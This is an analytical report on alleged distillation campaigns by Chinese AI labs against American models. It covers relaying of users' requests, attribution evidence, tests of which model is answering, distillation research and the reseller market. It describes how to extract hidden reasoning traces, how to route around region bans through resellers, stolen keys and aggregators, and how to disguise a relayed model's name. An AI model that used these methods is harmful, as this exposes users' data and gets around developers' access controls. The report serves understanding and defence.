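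Other exchanges contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many had reached the Chinese models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic says it has no indication that the data of people in the US was exposed in Xiaomi's case. NDTV Profit reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the same conduct by an American lab would be "a large privacy scandal".

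Anthropic thinks the practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service, but it doesn't name a specific law or clause. For users in China, the obvious candidate is the Personal Information Protection Law. A company that sends personal information abroad must tell the person who will receive it and why, and if it relies on consent, it must ask for that separately. Users who believed Kimi was answering them could not have agreed to send anything to Anthropic. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

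The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can apply to a Chinese company that offers its service to people in the EU. The company must tell users who receives their data, at least by category, and must have a contract with anyone who processes the data on its behalf. If Moonshot reached Claude through accounts in false names, it had no contract of its own that obliged Anthropic to protect its users' data, even if its privacy policy permitted sharing with "service providers", as such policies often do. A court or regulator would still have to establish that European users were affected.

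Both laws protect people, but much of the exposed material was corporate or military. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law cover the corporate material. China's data security rules also restrict the export of data that the state considers important. Beijing fears that military, policing and corporate information leaked to the US in breach of those rules, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which relays The Information's reporting.

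### Could there be another explanation?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and published its report as it prepared to sell shares. Its records contain the requests Claude received and the answers it sent back. They do not directly record what appeared on a Kimi user's screen, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established what users saw.

Anthropic could have worked out from long conversations whether users saw Claude's answers. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If Claude proposes two fixes, and the next request contains that answer followed by the complaint "the second one crashes", the user must have seen the answer. If a company instead replays a finished session, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did, the earlier answers come from the company's own model and the whole session can arrive at once. An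 auditor with access to the records could check which of these happened in an afternoon.

A more innocent explanation is that Moonshot was comparing Kimi's quality with Claude's. Developers often send the same question to several models to see how theirs measures up. Moonshot could have shown users Kimi's answers while sending copies of their requests to Claude. This would not be relaying, though it would expose the users just as much. It would explain the real users' material in Anthropic's records, but not the extraction of reasoning traces or any conversations that continued from Claude's answers.

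A third-party tool could also be responsible. Some harnesses and aggregators switch to a second model when the first is slow or unavailable, and a user may have forgotten choosing that setting. A request meant for Kimi would then reach Claude without Moonshot's involvement. The proxy services add to the uncertainty because different customers share their accounts. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba also used, so an account alone can't identify the lab behind a request.

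Misconfigured tools probably don't explain thousands of fraudulent accounts, though, and they would not save thinking signatures for later extraction. Anthropic also describes how DeepSeek searched for harness names and tagged users, details that normally only someone with access to DeepSeek's routing code or internal labels would know. Anthropic could have seen such code if DeepSeek's engineers had used Claude to write it, but Anthropic doesn't say that they did. If Anthropic has the code, publishing a few lines would support the accusation more than publishing another total.

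### Testing which model answers

An outsider can test whether a company is serving the model it advertises, even without access to anyone's records. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so a tester can run the advertised model on rented chips, send the same prompts to the company's API, and compare the answers.

Single answers are no use for this, because a model that picks its words at random will answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compare whole collections of answers. Their method measures how similar answers are within each collection and between the two:

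D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference model, y and y′ are two from the API, E is the average over many pairs, and k scores how similar two answers are. A simple k counts the positions at which both answers have the same character. If the two sources answer in the same way, D is zero apart from chance variation.

Suppose a tester asks for a number from 1 to 10. The reference model answers 7 in 70% of cases and 3 in the rest, while the API does the reverse. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the same source match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two answers from different sources match with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. So D = 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32. To see whether chance could explain a value this large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and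 compute D for each split.

A test of this kind caught a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Those 11 may not have swapped the model, since compressing a model to save memory also changes its answers. To show that Claude is behind an API, a tester would also have to compare the API's answers with those from Anthropic's own service and find a match.

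Selective relaying makes the test much weaker. If the API takes only a tenth of its answers from the other model, D falls to a hundredth, from 0.32 to 0.0032 in the example. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider swaps in another model for only some requests. Token probabilities give stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them. They also discuss secure hardware that could certify which model is running, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

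A tester who sent DeepSeek a million plain prompts would never trigger its alleged filter for harnesses such as Claude Code. To trigger it, the tester would have to send realistic work through those harnesses from many accounts, since DeepSeek supposedly selected only some of the tagged users.

Old conversations may be the best evidence still available, because this summer's alleged relaying can't be repeated. A user who saved a session could run it through the published weights and compute how likely the advertised model, Kimi, was to write each token of the answer. An answer from Claude should look less likely, on average, than one from Kimi. The user would need the right version of Kimi and any hidden instructions that came with the request. If Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, the two models would write more alike and the gap would shrink.

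Researchers have mostly looked for sellers who save money by advertising an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial APIs that claim to resell leading models, reports that nearly half of its identity checks failed. A company that passes requests to a rival's model supplies a more expensive model than the one it advertises, so its users have less reason to complain or investigate.

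Asking a model for its name is the easiest way to check which model is answering, but one of the least reliable. A model trained on Claude's answers, or on web pages full of them, may call itself Claude even when it is running on Moonshot's chips. Claude Code also begins its requests by telling the model that it is Claude Code, so a DeepSeek model used there may repeat that name. A company relaying requests to Claude can hide this by instructing Claude to call itself Kimi, or by replacing the name before the answer reaches the user.

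### Routing that users know about

Many ordinary products pass requests to other companies' models. This is the main function of aggregators such as OpenRouter, and many coding tools let users choose among competing developers' models. When Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in 2024, Siri asked users for permission before sending their questions to OpenAI. These requests take much the same technical path as those in Anthropic's account of Moonshot.

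Apple had an agreement with OpenAI, and its users could refuse to have their requests sent to OpenAI. A company doesn't have to ask users every time, but it can name the model's developer in its terms and require that developer by contract to protect the data. For privacy, it matters more that users know where their requests go than that the answer carries the developer's name. A company may sell another developer's model under its own brand if the contract allows it and the company tells customers who processes their data.

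Moonshot could have offered Kimi users the same choice only with a model that its developer was willing to supply. Anthropic was unwilling to supply Claude, so naming Claude on the screen would have solved the users' problem but also revealed the breach.

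## How large are the known campaigns, and how much have they helped?

The relayed requests that Anthropic counted are a small part of the traffic it attributes to Chinese labs. Its largest figure is for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, at more than 151 million exchanges in three months. No outsider has audited any of these totals, and the companies that publish them don't all count the same things.

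### The disclosures of 2026

Google and OpenAI both made their accusations on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a Google report on a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, meant to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google did not name a company. In a letter to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding but did not say how many prompts were involved. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

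Anthropic published its first accusations later that month. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June. The three US agencies issued their advisory on 8 September, and Anthropic published a second report two days later. OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports the figures from OpenAI's post.

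| Who says it | Date in 2026 | Accused | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Computer Weekly | 12 February | No company named | 100,000+ in one campaign | Not given | None |
| OpenAI, in Just Security | 12 February | DeepSeek | Not given | Not given | Employees' code for accessing US models |
| Anthropic | 23 February | DeepSeek | 150,000+ | About 24,000 for all three companies | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
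| Anthropic | 23 February | Moonshot | 3.4 million+ | Hundreds, within the same total | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| Anthropic | 23 February | MiniMax | 13 million+ | Within the same total | Metadata, infrastructure and product timetable |
| Anthropic, in Uren | June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000+ | Operators' affiliation with Alibaba |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Millions" | Not given | No records published |
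| Anthropic | 10 September | Alibaba | 151 million+, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | "High confidence", from metadata and account signals |
| Anthropic | 10 September | Moonshot | 23 million+, May to July | 5,380 in the relaying network | Same |
| Anthropic | 10 September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million+, 14 days in July | Not given | Same |
| Anthropic | 10 September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million+, 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation | Same |
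| Anthropic | 10 September | Xiaomi | 400,000+, 20 days in March and April | 1,500+ | Same |
| Anthropic | 10 September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Same |
| OpenAI, in Johnson | 30 September | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | 4,000, later 15,000 | None given |

### What the totals count

Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times its February total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

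An exchange is one request and one reply, which is not the same as one training example. A coding session can include dozens of exchanges, and a lab may send the same material through Claude more than once. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai in ten days of June, and says Z.ai used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected.

OpenAI counted only requests that fitted a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, and its figure covers just two days, at about four requests per user. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot. Anthropic's totals include cleaning and grading as well as extraction, so the gap between OpenAI's 16,000 and Anthropic's 151 million does not mean that Chinese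 labs prefer Claude to GPT.

Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or 640,000 a day. Even if all of these came after 1 May, the September total leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic and kept going after Anthropic's accusation became public, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but it reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, so an increase on this scale is possible.

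The accounts described in the letter sent an average of 26 requests a day each. At the later peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent about 850 a day each, or one roughly every 100 seconds around the clock.

Some of this traffic may be ordinary engineering. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure and to research model architectures, and NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code to write and improve its own software. Anthropic presents its totals as the scale of distillation attacks but does not explain how it separated attacks from a programmer's everyday requests. But the totals also leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect and the transcripts that SenseTime bought from data vendors.

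### How firm is the attribution?

Anthropic's February post gave more specific evidence than an address in China. It said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in step, and that request metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

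Metadata can show who used Claude but not why, since a researcher at DeepSeek might just use it to write code. Anthropic infers the purpose from the prompts. It says it saw variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. A programmer would rarely need that, but it is useful for training a model to reason. Anthropic's inference is reasonable if it describes the prompts accurately.

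For its September accusations, Anthropic gave more detail about the methods and less about how it identified each lab. It says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic could read the instruction in its own logs, but those logs would not normally show which models Alibaba trained, and Anthropic does not explain in the report how it knows.

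The accusation against Moonshot over OpenAI's hidden reasoning has less public evidence behind it. OpenAI says people acting for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it doesn't know whether all of the activity is related. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to provide more information "for security reasons".

Independent researchers have confirmed that the method works. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, they gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware, they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran their tests in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the campaign, so a few of the earliest requests may have been theirs, but their tests would not explain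 thousands of users later in the month.

The best evidence that outsiders can check comes from Chinese researchers. The Reuters investigation found published papers in which researchers at Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe training on material from OpenAI's models. These papers confirm the practice, but they describe using thousands of examples rather than millions and don't mention fraudulent accounts.

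### The models in the government's advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies, five of which Anthropic also accuses. The sixth, StepFun, appears only in the agencies' advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. The agencies may know things no single company can see, but they may also rely on what Anthropic and other AI companies told them, so their agreement with Anthropic may not be independent confirmation.

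The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least nine of the twelve came out after both had been released. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. The later American models include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5, released on 7 August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September.

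The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept both names for its updates. It updated R1 on 28 May 2025, late enough to use answers from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews but too early for GPT-5. It released V3.1 on 21 August, only two weeks after GPT-5, and V3.2 on 1 December. Only V3.2 could have used much material from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These later versions would explain most of the list, but they contradict the agencies' own end date of mid-2025. The agencies may also have listed every model that DeepSeek queried, whether or not its answers went into R1 or V3.

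The difference matters because the original R1 made DeepSeek famous. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" came out early enough to have been used to train it. Most came out later, so the list cannot show that distillation produced R1.

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, more than a year before the alleged campaign. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't prohibit training other models on its outputs. If Moonshot ran it on its own chips, it is hard to see what was unauthorised, but the agencies don't distinguish it from the other models on the list.

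The agencies also claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its report two days later, Anthropic said that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or its more capable Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to other models. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic published only a selection of cases and the agencies may have had other sources, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the agencies' claim.

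The accounts of Z.ai's campaign are more consistent. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the agencies as saying that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning. Anthropic says Z.ai collected reasoning traces from Opus 4.8 in June.

The agencies' estimate of the total, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", is too vague to use. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

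### Denials and counter-accusations

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations" and credited China's progress in AI to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

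The Commerce Ministry also claims that the US has "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In one reported example, Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. The example supports the ministry's argument that distillation is common, but it doesn't rebut the accusation of fraud.

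Neither ministry addressed the specific accounts, dates or volumes. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when the advisory came out. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's researchers had told the reviewers that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which contain text from other companies' models. They therefore denied only deliberate copying, and only for R1, not for DeepSeek's later models.

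### Early experiments on imitation

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested whether a small model could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. The researchers fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

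Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before this training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy, and the raters had not noticed its mistakes. Training on more answers barely helped, but starting from a larger model did help.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the test. After training on those, the same model scored 27%, which closed most of the gap. This suggests that imitation worked for a narrow task but did not raise general ability. The experiment is a poor guide to the campaigns of 2026, because it used models that are weak by today's standards and answers without long reasoning traces.

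### Learning from reasoning traces

Muennighoff and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement from far less data in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

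Training raised the number of problems the Qwen model solved in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 8 of 30 to 15. It solved 17 when the researchers made it think for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score rose from 49% to nearly 60%.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. The model solved 11 of the competition problems with 1,000 random examples from the same collection, and 16 with all 59,000. The result with all 59,000 differed from the result with the 1,000 selected examples by only one problem, which could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no sign that 59 times as much data helped much. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor measure of how much it helped.

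Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason from the enormous amount of text in its pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples taught it to use that ability. On this view, the benefit of distillation depends on what the student already knows. This makes the experiment hard to interpret, because Alibaba may have already trained Qwen on other companies' models, in which case the "before" score would include some of that benefit.

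In a larger experiment, described in the R1 paper, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the AIME problems on average, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples, the model solved only 47%.

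For a small model, then, learning from a strong teacher worked better than extensive trial and error. The advantage was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the distilled model scored 62.1% and the one trained by trial and error scored 55%. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, so it had access to the full reasoning. A lab that has to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning would probably get less complete material.

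Yue and colleagues asked whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k tries is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

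A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, but more tries do not help a model that can never solve it.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first try. With enough tries, the base models caught up or moved ahead, so the training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems the base models could already solve. A model that had learned from R1's traces stayed ahead of its base model even with many tries, so distillation apparently gave it new ways of solving problems. The researchers tested small models, mainly on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a leading lab's largest model.

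How well a distilled model performs depends on how its training data is prepared, as well as on the teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) describes more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, filter answers and pick a teacher. The resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, learned from 1.2 million examples written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a weaker model than R1. It still scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Better data preparation more than made up for the weaker teacher, though the two projects started from different Qwen models, which may explain part of the gap.

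### More recent measurements

Epoch AI has measured some publicly available distilled models. CNAS calls these measurements limited and says they show a meaningful improvement on specific benchmarks. This result fits the experiments of 2025, which also tested skills with clear right answers, such as mathematics and programming. It doesn't show that a distilled model is better at open-ended work or at long tasks where nobody can check each step.

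Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. The research also found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the size of the improvement, the student model or the tests.

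The s1 results make the claim plausible, since a student model trained on biology textbooks could use that knowledge better once it has learned to reason. Gudibande and colleagues found no such spread from one skill to others, but they did not train their models on reasoning traces. Without Anthropic's figures, nobody can say how far the effect extends.

These experiments do not measure the engineering time a lab saves by using Claude, which would help the lab even if it never trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments, and that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

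### Why nobody has measured the gain to a leading lab

All these student models were much weaker than their teachers. A leading Chinese lab starts from a far stronger model, so it has less to gain from each answer, and it has also done a great deal of its own training. According to CNAS, measuring what distillation adds would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without.

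Outsiders lack the baseline model, private training data and distilled data they would need to measure how much distillation helped the lab, which collected the distilled data from several American companies. CNAS estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites an Epoch AI projection that they will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The result might also go out of date quickly. Labs began by extracting reasoning and later added data cleaning and grading. CNAS expects the effect of a rival's grades to differ between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

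Comparing finished models does not show how much distillation helped either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, because programming skill may be easier to extract. But a lab with limited resources might also concentrate on programming because customers pay for it.

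These difficulties are real, but CNAS overstates some of them. Its cost estimate fits the largest American models, whereas MiniMax's final training runs cost about $32 million in a year, on Denain and Wu's figures. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published the weights of some base models. Anthropic could fine-tune one of these on its own records of the suspicious exchanges and report how much the model improved. The experiment would not reproduce Moonshot's mixture of data, but it would be much cheaper than training a model twice from scratch.

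CNAS argues that the labs' behaviour is itself evidence that distillation helps, because doing it on this scale would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error". This shows that the labs expect a benefit, but the benefit needn't be large. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post would have cost at most about $16 million at list price, and Uren reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude for 70% to 90% less. A lab could reasonably spend a few million dollars on a modest improvement. The argument is stronger for Alibaba, which allegedly collected nine times as many exchanges.

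CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who has said that China's AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Both comments concern how common the practice is, and neither man estimated how much worse the models would be without it.

### The core of development or one ingredient?

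NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it, and say it has significantly shortened development times and reduced costs. They base the first claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort and suggest that the labs distil routinely. Alibaba's alleged use of Claude for three successive versions of Qwen also suggests this. But a routine part of development isn't necessarily the most important one, and the agencies published no comparison between a model with distilled data and one without it.

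The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. But the distilled data may not have cost DeepSeek much. On Lambert's assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contain fewer than 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $150,000 even at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek may also have collected much more from other companies' models. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, most of the saving came from not having to do the research behind the answers.

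R1-Zero is strong evidence that the labs' own engineering contributed to their progress. DeepSeek trained this experimental version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples to imitate. Software checked the final answers and rewarded the correct ones. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. The base model may have been trained on text from American models, but that training came before the 15.6% score. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without them.

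In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert also doubts that grades from a rival's model help much. He thinks distillation matters less than it once did, but he bases this on experience with models much smaller than Kimi K3 or the latest Qwen, and he has no access to those labs' data.

How much a lab gains may also depend on what data it already has. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued in June 2026 that independent labs such as Moonshot distil because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the labs inside large companies. Weeks later, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. Alibaba may still need distillation less than Moonshot does, but its absence from the earlier accusations was poor evidence that it wasn't distilling.

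Both sides could be partly right about different companies and skills. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could teach a model mathematics without a rival's reasoning, because software can check the answers. It doesn't show that Moonshot or Alibaba could have done the same for long programming tasks, which need realistic exercises and much better graders. Anthropic says these are the skills the labs have targeted most.

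### What a four-month lag can show

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Either copying or independent work could explain this gap. If Chinese labs copy each new American model, they could spend a month collecting answers, two training and one testing. But a lab with good engineers that reads published research and runs its own reinforcement learning could also be four months behind.

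The four-month lag reflects everything the labs did, including distillation. Isolating the effect of distillation would require knowing how far behind they would have been without it. If they would have been five months behind, distillation shortened the lag by one month, and if they would have been a year behind, it shortened the lag by eight.

The estimate also compares open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese labs that distil with labs that don't. Some open models are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Release dates can also make the lag look shorter than the real difference in ability, because an American company may test a finished model for months before selling it, while a Chinese lab may publish its model as soon as training ends. If the tests mostly cover mathematics and programming, where distillation seems to work best, the lag could be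 much longer for other kinds of work.

A change in the lag would be more informative than its length. If the lag grew soon after American companies cut off access to their models' reasoning, and the labs' supply of chips had not fallen at the same time, that would suggest the labs had depended on that access.

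## How do barred companies reach the models, and who along the way can see it?

The labs accused of these campaigns cannot openly buy access to Claude. Anthropic does not sell it in China. Since September 2025, it has also refused any customer more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever the customer operates, according to Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the businesses that get around these rules. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use Claude, and a lab's requests can pass through the same accounts.

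### Hosted model services and aggregators

The NSA, CISA and FBI list cloud providers and aggregators among the routes the accused labs use. A company that uses Claude through AWS pays AWS, which keeps a share and passes the rest to Anthropic. Many businesses prefer buying this way because AWS already holds their data and a single contract covers everything.

A barred lab could use the same service through a company that AWS accepts as a customer, or with someone else's key. CNAS reports that in December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen keys to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The service's customers were making deepfake images, not training models, but a lab could buy stolen keys in the same way, and the keys' owners would get the bill.

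Aggregators such as OpenRouter earn money by passing requests to many companies' models. Developers like them because they can connect their software once and switch models when one is slow or expensive. An aggregator can send requests under its own account and from its own servers, so a Chinese lab's request looks to Anthropic like any other request from OpenRouter. It can also spread a customer's requests over several companies, so that none of them sees the full volume. CNAS notes that the aggregator has the records that would identify the customer but no duty to share them. A lab can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines, and then no outside company has those records.

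### The reseller market

An unauthorised reseller, or transfer station, runs servers outside China that forward its customers' requests under accounts it has collected. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian found that the usual price was 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, a discount of about 86% at 7 yuan to the dollar. A post in the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* gives a similar range, a fifth to a tenth of the official price.

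The software engineer Matt Lenhard found even lower prices in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), which lists median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest of the 49 resellers he tracks. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $61. That is about 0.13 yuan, or 2 cents, per dollar of credit, though Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13.

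Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals" because a reseller can earn money from the same customer in three ways. It can get accounts cheaply and charge a markup, secretly supply less than the customer paid for, and sell the customer's conversations.

According to Qian, cheap accounts come from free trial credit, other people's unused quota, education and corporate discounts, and monthly subscriptions that several customers share. Some come from stolen cards, but she could not establish how many. If a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $3,000 at API prices, a reseller charging 1 yuan per dollar of that usage would take in 3,000 yuan, or about $430, more than twice the price of the subscription. At the price of Lenhard's package, it would take in only about $55, so it would need nearly free accounts or another source of income.

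One such source is model swapping, since a customer who pays for Opus can't easily tell when a cheaper model answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested resellers that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 84% of answers to medical questions were correct through Google's own API, compared with about 37% through the resellers. Qian describes this as an audit of 17 services, but the researchers tested answers from only three and surveyed the other 14.

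Resellers can also sell transcripts of the conversations as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these sales, and that cheap tokens were just meant to attract customers. She could not verify that resellers systematically sell transcripts. Four months later, Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought such transcripts. This supports the developers' account in one case, but Anthropic has a stake in the matter.

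Few operators run the whole business. Some sell accounts or payment cards, others combine hundreds of accounts into a pool, and others sell access to the public. Qian argues that this division of work makes the market hard to shut down, because if a provider bans one reseller's accounts, that reseller's suppliers and customers move to another.

Estimates of the market's size depend on what the researchers counted. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 reseller servers from eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026). Some of these servers may not be businesses, since nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs by the same developer, which a few friends could also install to share an account. The count may also miss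 many resellers, because Lenhard found that almost every one he examined used different software.

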